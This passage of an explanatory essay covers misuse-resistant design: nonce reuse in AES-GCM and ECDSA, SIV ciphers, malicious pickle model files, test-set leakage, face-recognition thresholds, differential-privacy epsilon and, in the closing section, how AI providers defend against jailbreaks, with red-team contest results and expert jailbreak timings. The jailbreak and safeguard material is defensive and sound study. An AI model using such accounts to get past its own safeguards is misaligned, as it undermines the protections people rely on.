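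The header is data that the cipher protects against alteration but does not hide, such as an address. The attacker chooses every input and may use the same nonce as often as they like. They may not submit the same header, nonce and message for encryption twice, or ask the decryption box to undo what the encryption box has just produced, because either would give the answer away at once. Their score, called the advantage, is

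Pr[says "real" when the boxes are real] − Pr[says "real" when the boxes are fake].

Someone who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and someone who is always right has an advantage of 1. An encryption scheme is misuse-resistant if no attacker with realistic time and computing power can get an advantage noticeably above 0. This definition covers both secrecy and forgery. If a ciphertext revealed anything about the message beyond its length, the attacker could tell it from random bits. If the attacker forged a ciphertext, the decryption box would accept it, and the attacker would know the box was real.

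An attacker can win this game against AES-GCM with two requests. The attacker submits "SELL" and "HOLD" with the same nonce and computes the XOR of the two encrypted messages. If the result is 1B 0A 00 08, the XOR of the two words, the attacker says "real". Random bits would produce that result only once in 4.3 billion attempts, so the attacker's advantage is almost exactly 1.

The ordinary definition of secure encryption with a nonce is the same game with one more rule, that the attacker may not repeat a nonce when encrypting. AES-GCM does well under that rule, but the definition doesn't cover a programmer who repeats a nonce by mistake. Rogaway and Shrimpton removed the rule and let the attacker choose any nonces, so nobody has to predict how programmers will mishandle them. A scheme that meets their definition is safe with a constant nonce, a counter that restarts, or nonces picked by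 an attacker. They noted that every scheme proposed up to then failed if a nonce repeated.

### How SIV works

Rogaway and Shrimpton also designed a scheme that meets their definition. They called it SIV, for "synthetic initialization vector", because it computes the IV from the message itself. It has two secret keys, and encryption takes three steps:

1. Apply a keyed function to the header, the nonce and the message, using the first key. The result is the synthetic IV, a string of 128 bits. To anyone without the key, the function's outputs must look random.
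2. Encrypt the message in counter mode with the second key, starting the counter from the synthetic IV.
3. Send the synthetic IV along with the encrypted message.

The recipient uses the synthetic IV to decrypt the message, then recomputes the IV from the result. If the two IVs differ, someone has altered the message and the recipient discards it.

If the broker now sends "SELL" and "HOLD" with the same nonce, the first step produces two unrelated IVs. These lead to two unrelated keystreams, so the XOR of the encrypted messages no longer reveals anything. The synthetic IV also serves as a tag. A forger would have to send a ciphertext that decrypts to a message whose IV matches the one they sent, and each attempt has about a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding.

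Rogaway and Shrimpton proved that for an attacker who makes *q* requests,

advantage against SIV ≤ advantage against the keyed function + advantage against counter mode + *q*/2¹²⁸.

The last term is negligible for any realistic *q*. Anyone who can break SIV can therefore break either the keyed function or counter mode (with properly random IVs) in about the same time.

SIV still lets an eavesdropper learn when a sender repeats a message with the same header and nonce, because the ciphertext is also the same. Any scheme that computes its output from these inputs alone has this leak, which is why the game forbids the attacker to submit the same inputs twice. The leak hardly matters for long, varied messages, but it could matter a great deal to the broker. If the broker always uses the same nonce, an eavesdropper who sees the share price drop after a particular ciphertext can guess that it means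 "SELL" the next time it appears.

### AES-GCM-SIV and its costs

AES-GCM-SIV, the cipher that strongMan adopted after its repair, applies the same idea using much of the machinery of AES-GCM, so that it can benefit from the same hardware. Gueron, Langley and Lindell (2019), in *AES-GCM-SIV*, specify it as follows:

1. Use AES to derive two new keys from the main key and the nonce, one for authentication and one for encryption.
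2. Combine the header, the message and their lengths into a single 16-byte block, using the authentication key and a multiplication similar to the one in AES-GCM.
3. XOR the nonce into that block, set one bit to 0 and encrypt the block with AES. The result is the tag.
4. Set one bit of the tag to 1, use it as the starting value of the counter, and encrypt the message in counter mode.
5. Send the encrypted message followed by the tag.

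Gueron and colleagues give an example with the message "Hello world", the header "example" and a random nonce. The table shows the values in hexadecimal.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| "Hello world" | 48 65 6C 6C 6F 20 77 6F 72 6C 64 |
| Tag | 4F BC DE B7 E4 79 3F 4A 1D 7E 4F AA 70 10 0A F1 |
| Keystream computed from the tag | 15 51 F2 C1 78 7E 81 DE AC 9A 99 |
| Encrypted message | 5D 34 9E AD 17 5E F6 B1 DE F6 FD |

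A different message would have had a different tag and so, under the same nonce, an entirely different keystream.

The drawback of AES-GCM-SIV is that the sender must process the whole message before sending any of it, because the first encrypted byte depends on the tag and the tag depends on the last byte of the message. A camera using AES-GCM can start transmitting a recording before the recording ends, but with AES-GCM-SIV the programmer would have to divide the recording into separate messages. The extra pass over the data also slows encryption. Gueron and colleagues report that it runs at about two-thirds of the speed of AES-GCM, although decryption is only about 5% slower for messages of a few kilobytes or more.

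The design makes another mistake more tempting. The recipient's program has to decrypt a message before it can check the tag, so it briefly holds text that an attacker may have altered. Gueron and colleagues forbid programs to release this text before the check. However, they warn that a large message may not fit in a small device's memory, which could lead a programmer to release it in pieces before checking the tag.

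Gueron and colleagues also advise against deliberately using a fixed nonce and relying on the protection. They recommend random nonces, partly because reusing a nonce reveals when two messages are identical. Random nonces also let a sender safely encrypt 2⁶⁴ messages of up to 128 kilobytes with one main key, because AES-GCM-SIV derives new keys for each nonce. NIST's limit for AES-GCM is 2³² messages.

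When two computers exchange messages in order, they can use a running count for their nonces, as TLS 1.3 does, which takes less computation. Böck and colleagues point out that a program that gets the nonce wrong this way cannot communicate with correct ones, so its makers will soon notice. That would earn a 5 on Russell's scale, because a program that makes the mistake always fails. But the method requires a reliable count, which is hard to keep if, for example, several computers encrypt with the same key. Gueron and colleagues suggest AES-GCM-SIV for those cases.

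*Advances in NIST Symmetric-Key Standards* (Sönmez Turan, 2026) lists nonce misuse in AES-GCM as a major remaining risk. NIST considered repairing AES-GCM but feared the repaired version would be much slower. It plans to address the problem with new modes called accordions, which treat a message of any length as a single block.

### Signatures and the PlayStation 3

Digital signatures have a similar weakness, and a single mistake can cost the signer their private key. The signer uses that key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. ECDSA, a common signature algorithm, needs a new secret random number *k* for each signature. It computes a number *r* from *k*, and then

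*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*) / *k*,

where *z* is a digest of the message (a short number computed from it), *d* is the private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. One signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*. If the signer uses the same *k* for a second message, *r* is also the same, which anyone can see, and the two equations are enough to find both unknowns:

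*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) and *d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *z*₁) / *r*.

Sony made this mistake when it signed software for its PlayStation 3 console. In December 2010 a group of hackers called fail0verflow announced that Sony had used the same *k* repeatedly and that they could calculate its private key. Anyone with the key could sign a program that the console would accept as Sony's own.

Ed25519, a signature algorithm that the designers of NaCl published with two colleagues in 2011, needs no random number to sign a message. It computes the equivalent of *k* by hashing the message with a secret derived from the private key, so different messages get different values, as in SIV. Signing the same message twice produces the same signature, but this matters less than repeated output does in encryption, because whoever checks a signature usually has the message.

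Ed25519 still needs good randomness once, to create the private key. Because signing uses no randomness, an attacker who can disturb a chip while it signs, for example by briefly changing its voltage, may be able to work out the private key by comparing a faulty signature with a correct one for the same message. A fresh random number for each signature would make that comparison useless.

### Mistakes outside the definition

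A proof of misuse resistance covers only repeated nonces. AES-GCM-SIV cannot protect a programmer who writes the key into an app or derives it from a four-digit PIN. The attacker in the game also sees only the boxes' outputs, not how long they take. If a program compares two tags byte by byte and stops at the first difference, tiny delays can reveal how many of the first bytes of a forged tag are correct. Gueron and colleagues therefore require a comparison that always takes the same time, but the programmer who writes the cipher's code has to implement it correctly.

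Misuse resistance also does not guarantee key commitment, which means that nobody can create a ciphertext that decrypts successfully under two different keys. Neither AES-GCM nor AES-GCM-SIV has this property. In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis, Paul Grubbs and colleagues exploited this gap in AES-GCM to defeat Facebook's system for reporting abusive messages. They made an encrypted attachment that showed the recipient an abusive picture but appeared in the recipient's report to Facebook as a harmless one.

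The proof of misuse resistance does not rule out the Facebook attack. Its security game models honest people who share a random key and may mishandle nonces, and an outside attacker who does not know the key. In the Facebook attack, a sender who was entitled to use the encryption chose the keys and misused it deliberately. Sönmez Turan lists misuse resistance and commitment as separate goals for new standards.

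Designers can also protect against misuse that the security definition does not cover. In an early version of AES-GCM-SIV, Daniel Bleichenbacher found that someone who controlled the main key could force the authentication key to be zero, so that the tag no longer depended on the header. This broke no standard requirement, because it did harm only if a programmer relied on the header being secret, which the cipher never promised. But Gueron and colleagues considered this misuse plausible and changed the design.

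### Assumptions that can fail

Rogaway and Shrimpton proved that SIV is secure if its components are, and in practice the components are built from AES. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, but cryptographers trust it because experts have been trying to break it since the late 1990s without success. If someone did break it, AES-GCM-SIV would probably fail too, even for programmers who had made no mistakes.

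AI has recently made such attacks easier to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an improved attack on a version of AES weakened by repeating the cipher's scrambling step fewer times. It also describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Neither attack affected any system in use.

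A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had independently revealed flaws in some of the cryptography on which internet security depends. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. Any security proof that assumed the affected mathematics was sound therefore had a false premise, and no library design could have made up for it.

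The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement does not mention AES, so it is not evidence against AES-GCM-SIV. The companies urge everyone to move faster to NIST's post-quantum standards, which they say the weaknesses do not affect, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Those standards replace algorithms for exchanging keys and signing messages, not AES, which suggests that the weaknesses are in algorithms of that kind. Ed25519 is one of the algorithms the new standards are meant to replace, but the companies have not said whether it is affected.

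## Which mistakes in machine learning can better-designed tools prevent?

Many mistakes in machine learning resemble the fixed IV in aes-js. Someone accepts a default or does two steps in the wrong order, but the program still runs and its output shows no sign of the mistake. Better tools can prevent some of these mistakes as cleanly as NaCl prevents mistakes in cryptography, but others depend on a number that no toolmaker can choose well for everybody.

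### Model files that run code

Anyone who downloads a model has to load its weights from a file. Weights are only numbers, so loading them should be as harmless as opening a photograph. But PyTorch, the library most machine learning researchers use, has long saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects.

A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding an object. Python follows its instructions, looking up functions by name and calling them on given values until the object is complete. These can be almost any functions that Python can import, including the one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker only has to add that function's name, a command and an instruction to call the function. Python then runs the command while loading the file. The rest of the file can still hold a working model.

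In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One of them gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. Although an attacker is involved, the person who loads the file is making a mistake, just like a programmer who reuses a nonce and exposes messages to an eavesdropper.

PyTorch already had a safer loader, which accepts only numbers and a few simple structures, but people rarely used it. *What's with ML software and pickles?*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs by a software engineer who moved into machine learning, explains why. Programmers had to switch the loader on with an option called `weights_only`, and unless there was an attacker, switching it on could only break things. Leaving it off by default belongs at −7 on Russell's scale, along with the fixed IV.

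In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 made the safer loader the default, which raises the score to 7. Loading a file with unexpected contents now stops with an error message explaining how to allow them. Programs that loaded whole pickled models stopped working until someone edited them. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that the safer loader had a flaw before version 2.6 that let a malicious file run code even with `weights_only` switched on.

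Hugging Face's safetensors format removes the instructions altogether. The file consists of a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader has nothing to execute, so safetensors scores 10 for this one mistake, barring a bug in the loader. The format is also less flexible, and Made of Bugs notes that researchers often want to store nested structures or settings alongside the weights. A new kind of model also usually comes with its own code, which can be as malicious as a pickle file, although a deployer can read the code and stick to one version of it.

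### Test data that influence training

An analyst usually holds back part of the data, the test set, to estimate how well a model will do on new cases. If information from the test set influences training, a mistake called leakage, the estimate comes out too high. Leakage triggers no error message, and because it makes the results look better, the analyst has little reason to look for it.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. The reports don't show how common leakage is, because nobody had checked every paper in those fields. Leakage can overturn a field's conclusions. For example, researchers had believed that complex models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When Kapoor and Narayanan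 corrected the errors, most of the advantage disappeared.

An example with purely random data shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher has 20 patients and 10,000 genetic markers, and every diagnosis and every marker is a coin flip, so no marker predicts anything. The researcher keeps the markers that agree with the diagnosis in at least 16 of the 20 patients. The chance that a given marker does so by luck is

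(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%,

where the five numbers count the ways to agree in exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 patients. About 59 of the 10,000 markers therefore pass. Only then does the researcher split the patients at random into ten for training and ten for testing. The model predicts each diagnosis by a majority vote of the chosen markers. The table compares this with splitting the patients first.

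| | Choose markers, then split | Split, then choose markers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients used to choose markers | All 20 | The 10 training patients |
| Agreement required | 16 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Markers that pass by luck | About 59 | About 547 |
| Average agreement in the test patients | 81% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the vote on the test patients | Nearly 100% | About 50% |
| Accuracy of the vote on new patients | 50% | 50% |

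The researcher who chooses the markers before setting aside the test patients gets a nearly perfect score for a worthless model, because the choice used the test patients' data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman describe a similar simulation in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. With 50 cases and 5,000 random predictors, choosing the best 100 predictors using all the cases before testing gave an average measured error of 3%, when the true error was 50%.

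In scikit-learn, a popular Python library for this kind of analysis, choosing markers and training a model are separate steps, and nothing stops a programmer from running the first on all the data. A pipeline object joins them:

1. The programmer creates a pipeline containing the selection step and the model, and splits the data.
2. One command trains the whole pipeline on the training data, so it chooses markers from those patients only.
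3. Another command makes predictions for the test patients, using the markers already chosen.

If the programmer repeats the test with several different splits, as is common, scikit-learn retrains the whole pipeline each time. A pipeline that includes scaling also prevents an analyst from forgetting to scale new data before making a prediction.

Using a pipeline raises the score on Russell's scale from 3, where the programmer depends on the manual's warnings, to 7, where the obvious use is right. It can't score higher because a programmer can still choose the markers before passing the data to the pipeline. Organisers of prediction competitions get closer to 10 by keeping the test answers secret.

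A pipeline also cannot detect errors that depend on what the data mean. Records from the same patient may end up in both the training and test sets, or a model for predicting high blood pressure may use blood pressure medication as an input. Kapoor and Narayanan count both errors as leakage, and preventing them takes someone who understands the subject.

### Amazon's default threshold

Face recognition software scores how similar the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, by searching for all 535 members of Congress in a collection of 25,000 arrest photos, using Amazon's default settings. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been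 arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

The default threshold was 80%. In a blog post excerpted in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018), Amazon replied that 80% suits many general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99%. Amazon also repeated the test with the higher threshold and about 30 times as many faces, and found no false matches.

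Amazon's rerun is good evidence that the threshold matters, but it doesn't justify the default. ACLU of Northern California objected that Amazon made no effort to ask customers what they were using Rekognition for and set the same 80% default threshold for all of them. Amazon's advice on thresholds was also inconsistent. An Amazon spokesperson told Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) that police should use at least 95%. According to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, a 2017 post by Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office on searching arrest photos had used 85%.

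Amazon's default is probably right for someone sorting holiday photos, where it scores 7, but wrong for a police officer, where it scores −7. One reason is the number of comparisons. The ACLU's test made about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000) and produced 28 false matches, or roughly one error in 478,000 comparisons. That rate is excellent for checking whether two photos show the same person, but it would produce about 40 false matches for every search of a database of 19 million photos.

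### The British police threshold

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photos of people in custody. Police use an algorithm made by Cognitec to search it for faces from security cameras and phones. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm on about 180,000 photos for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not. The table shows how often the algorithm found the right person, and how often it returned a face when the person was not in the collection.

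| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

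At a match threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the collection was almost 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman. The person whose custody photo comes up may become a suspect. At 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the algorithm missed more of the people it should have found. It found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

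Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

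The police got fewer leads, but they may not have lost many useful ones. In the laboratory's test, even the strictest threshold lost only about 8% of the correct matches, whereas the police lost three-quarters of their results. Most of those lost results may have been false matches, or police photos may be so much worse than the laboratory's clear ones that correct matches also score low. We can't tell which from the police figures, because they count possible matches without showing how many were correct.

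The Home Office (the ministry responsible for policing) and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests that it is about 0.8 or lower, because it reports a correct-match rate of over 99% at the police's setting, and the laboratory saw such rates only at those thresholds. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

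The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups. Until then, it relied on people to catch false matches. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each check a possible match and treat it as a lead instead of evidence. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

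In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how well those checks work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence. Some users had searched with photos that were blurred or showed several people, and the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned a possible match. That is well above the 14% under the stricter threshold.

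The police chiefs knew about the bias, so the reversal was not the same kind of mistake as repeating a nonce. An investigator who treats a match as proof does make a mistake, and training is the only safeguard against it, which is again a 3 on Russell's scale. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

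### Epsilon and the US census

The protection differential privacy gives depends on ε, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. Statisticians usually stay within this limit by adding random noise to the results. For a single count, such as the number of people in a village with a certain illness, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε.

| ε | Largest change in any probability (factor of e^ε) | Average error in a single count |
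|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 10 people |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 person |
| 1.61 | 5 | 0.6 people |
| 19.61 | 328 million | 0.05 people |

*On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) gives the example of 1.61, a value large enough to cover the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, even though nobody would call those two coins indistinguishable.

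The US Census Bureau set ε to 19.61 for the 2020 census. It divided this total among many statistics, so each had much more noise than the table's last row suggests. The factor of 328 million is only an upper limit on the increase in anyone's risk, but it is so high that the mathematical guarantee alone gives an individual almost no protection. Judson and Feigenbaum still think the method gave the census real privacy. They report that the loudest critics accepted trading some accuracy for privacy in principle, but thought the bureau had given up too much accuracy for too little privacy.

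There is no agreed way to choose ε. In an earlier Census Bureau project, a group used graphs of privacy against accuracy to pick a value that kept the data accurate enough. The group then tripled that value so that researchers could publish more results later without asking again. Some practitioners elsewhere admitted that their choice was arbitrary.

Judson and Feigenbaum argue that parameters like ε in differential privacy let computer scientists pass difficult social choices to whoever implements their methods. The designer proves that the method works for every ε, and the implementer must decide how much accuracy to give up to protect a person's privacy. The choice looks technical because it is expressed as a number in a formula. Researchers also have less incentive to study it. One survey found about 225 variants of differential privacy but included only a short paragraph on choosing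 ε.

A library can require a value for ε, so that a program without one fails at once. This earns a 5 for the mistake of omitting ε, but it is hard to score above 3 for the mistake of choosing a bad value. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and her colleagues have proposed a public registry in which organisations disclose the values they use. If the registry led to good conventions, the score for choosing a bad value could rise to 4.

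### Why only some choices have a safe default

According to Judson and Feigenbaum, cryptographers can in principle find one setting that is good enough for everybody. A longer key or nonce adds only a few bytes, and no honest user benefits from a weak one. Cryptographers can still be wrong about whether a scheme is secure. SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, had survived years of study when researchers broke it on a laptop within a day. But that attack proved SIKE insecure, whereas no experiment could show that 19.61 was the wrong value for a privacy-loss parameter.

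Loading only weights is a good default, as a long nonce is, because most users lose nothing by it and the few who need more can ask for it. Preventing analysts from using the test data to choose features also takes away nothing that an honest analyst wants. But any default for a face recognition threshold or for ε favours some people over others. Raising the threshold protects people in the database but can make crimes harder to solve. Lowering ε protects individuals but can make a small community disappear from the statistics.

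The right threshold also depends on facts the toolmaker may not know, such as the size of the database and the quality of the photos. It doesn't carry over from one algorithm to another, because each computes its scores differently. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that for live face recognition, which scans passers-by, London's police use a threshold of 0.64 and Essex Police use 55. We can't tell which force is stricter without knowing the algorithms.

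Toolmakers can still help when there is no safe default. Amazon could have required customers to state a purpose before their first search, just as Russell's memory function requires programmers to state whether the program may wait. A tool could also estimate both error rates from the customer's own photos before accepting a threshold. South Wales Police requires a written justification for lowering its threshold below 0.64, so that someone is accountable for the decision.

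If a tool must have a default, it should probably be the value whose errors users will notice. A hobbyist whose software misses half the photos of a cousin will soon lower the match threshold, but a detective who gets a plausible false match may never find out that it is wrong. The British police noticed within a month that they were missing leads and complained, while people whose photos came up by mistake could not complain because they had no way of knowing. If such a threshold is adjusted only in response to user feedback, it will tend to fall.

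### Model cards and other documentation

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every trained model come with a short document stating its intended uses, the uses it is unsuited to, and its accuracy for different groups of people. Many developers now publish model cards, but they often leave out the parts that would prevent misuse. In a study of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation much less often than the section on training.

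Even a complete card helps only if it reaches the people who act on the results. After the laboratory's test, the British police reissued their guidance to trained users of the database, but the inspectors still found investigators who did not know that a match was only a lead. Those investigators receive matches from the trained users and may never have seen the guidance. Printing the warning and the false match rate on every result would at least put the information in front of them.

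Safetensors protects even people who have never heard of pickle, whereas good documentation will still miss some users. Tools should therefore rule out mistakes where they can do so with few drawbacks. But no file format can stop a hospital from using a model on children when its makers tested it only on adults. Documentation also lets users make an informed choice of threshold. The laboratory's figures show that at a threshold of 0.7, about seven in ten searches for Black women who were not in the collection returned someone else, although users can still choose that setting.

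Kapoor and Narayanan also proposed documentation to deal with leakage, in the form of a "model info sheet" where researchers explain, for example, why each feature is legitimate and how they kept the test data separate. The sheet covers errors that a pipeline cannot detect, but a researcher who misunderstands leakage can fill it in wrongly, and readers need the code and data to check the answers.

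### Does research code need to be flexible?

Made of Bugs offers the best defence of pickle. Researchers write code to answer a question, and they throw most of it away. Someone testing a new kind of model may change a different part of it every day, and pickle can save the whole model, including custom parts, without any planning. A stricter format would require the researcher to describe each new part before saving it. The same few people usually write and load the file, so the danger is small.

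This is a reasonable defence of pickle within a research team. It does not justify the old default in PyTorch, which most people used to load files containing only numbers and simple structures. Made of Bugs makes the same criticism. Researchers get used to pickle where it is harmless, then also use it in tools and published models, where strangers load the files.

A toolmaker can also lose users by being too strict. Google's machine learning libraries largely avoided pickle, but Made of Bugs suggests that PyTorch probably overtook them because it is easier to learn and modify. Keyczar had a similar problem, since its security didn't help programmers who could not get it to work. PyTorch's current default is a sensible compromise, because a researcher who trusts a file can still load anything by setting `weights_only` to false, and a reviewer can search for that setting as they would for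 "hazmat".

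## Can a hosted model be made hard to use for harm?

PyTorch's developers cannot stop anyone from switching off its safer loader, but the provider of a hosted model can refuse a request, cut off the reply or close the customer's account. But some customers want to do harm and will look for a way around whatever stops them.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests about a subject, such as biological weapons, so the model could guide someone through a long project that they could not manage alone.

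### Four kinds of safeguard

Providers combine several safeguards because each one works from different information.

| Safeguard | Information it works from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | The current conversation | Who is asking and why |
| Classifiers on requests and replies | The current conversation, and sometimes the model's internal activity | Who is asking and why |
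| Monitoring of accounts | Many conversations over time | People who spread their requests over several providers |
| Wider access for verified users | The customer's identity and work | Dishonest staff at a trusted organisation |

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It has improved quickly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

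The classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. If a classifier's score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The provider can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, so it can respond to a new jailbreak in days or weeks.

Providers mostly monitor accounts after the fact, by looking for patterns in past conversations and banning offenders. Monitoring can also change how the model responds to a user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

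Verified access relaxes a model's safeguards for people who have a good reason to use its full abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for the public and has strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google also restricts its most capable hacking tools to a separate tier. Python's cryptography library similarly puts functions that are easy to misuse in a separate "hazmat" layer, but any programmer can use that layer, while Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos 5.

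### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the first ones:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language about what the model may discuss. The rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.
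2. A language model without refusal training wrote example requests and replies of both kinds. Other programs translated, reworded and disguised them to add variety.
3. The researchers fine-tuned one model on these examples to check requests and another to check replies.
4. The second classifier updates its score with every word or part of a word, so the system can stop a reply halfway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would have given. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, much as attackers usually defeat encryption by bypassing the cipher.

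The prototype also refused far too many innocent requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The reassuring test with human attackers used the prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate.

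Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successors in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the request classifier with one that reads each reply together with its request, because a reply can look harmless on its own. This took more compute, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to decide which exchanges it should check. In the final version, the classifier in front is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations. The main model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

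The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Cost relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Attack requests sent | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
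| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the differences in strength between the last three systems rest on only eight weaknesses in all and could easily be due to chance. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The third system had also survived the paid contest, but expert testers outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

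Even a successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of getting past the earliest classifiers and found that the model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Someone trying to build a weapon without expert knowledge would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. However, the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

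### Hours and dollars

Russell's scale leaves out deliberate misuse, but independent testers have begun to measure resistance to it in working time and money. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, times how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get biological weapons advice from the first, using an already public method. The second took them more than seven hours, and they had to invent a new method.

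That is roughly 40 times the effort, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. But its experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. Safeguards against biological misuse are also among the strongest, and those for other subjects are often much weaker. More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much a company invests in them.

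Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, gives similar figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Some providers' latest models took the team about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and others took about five hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

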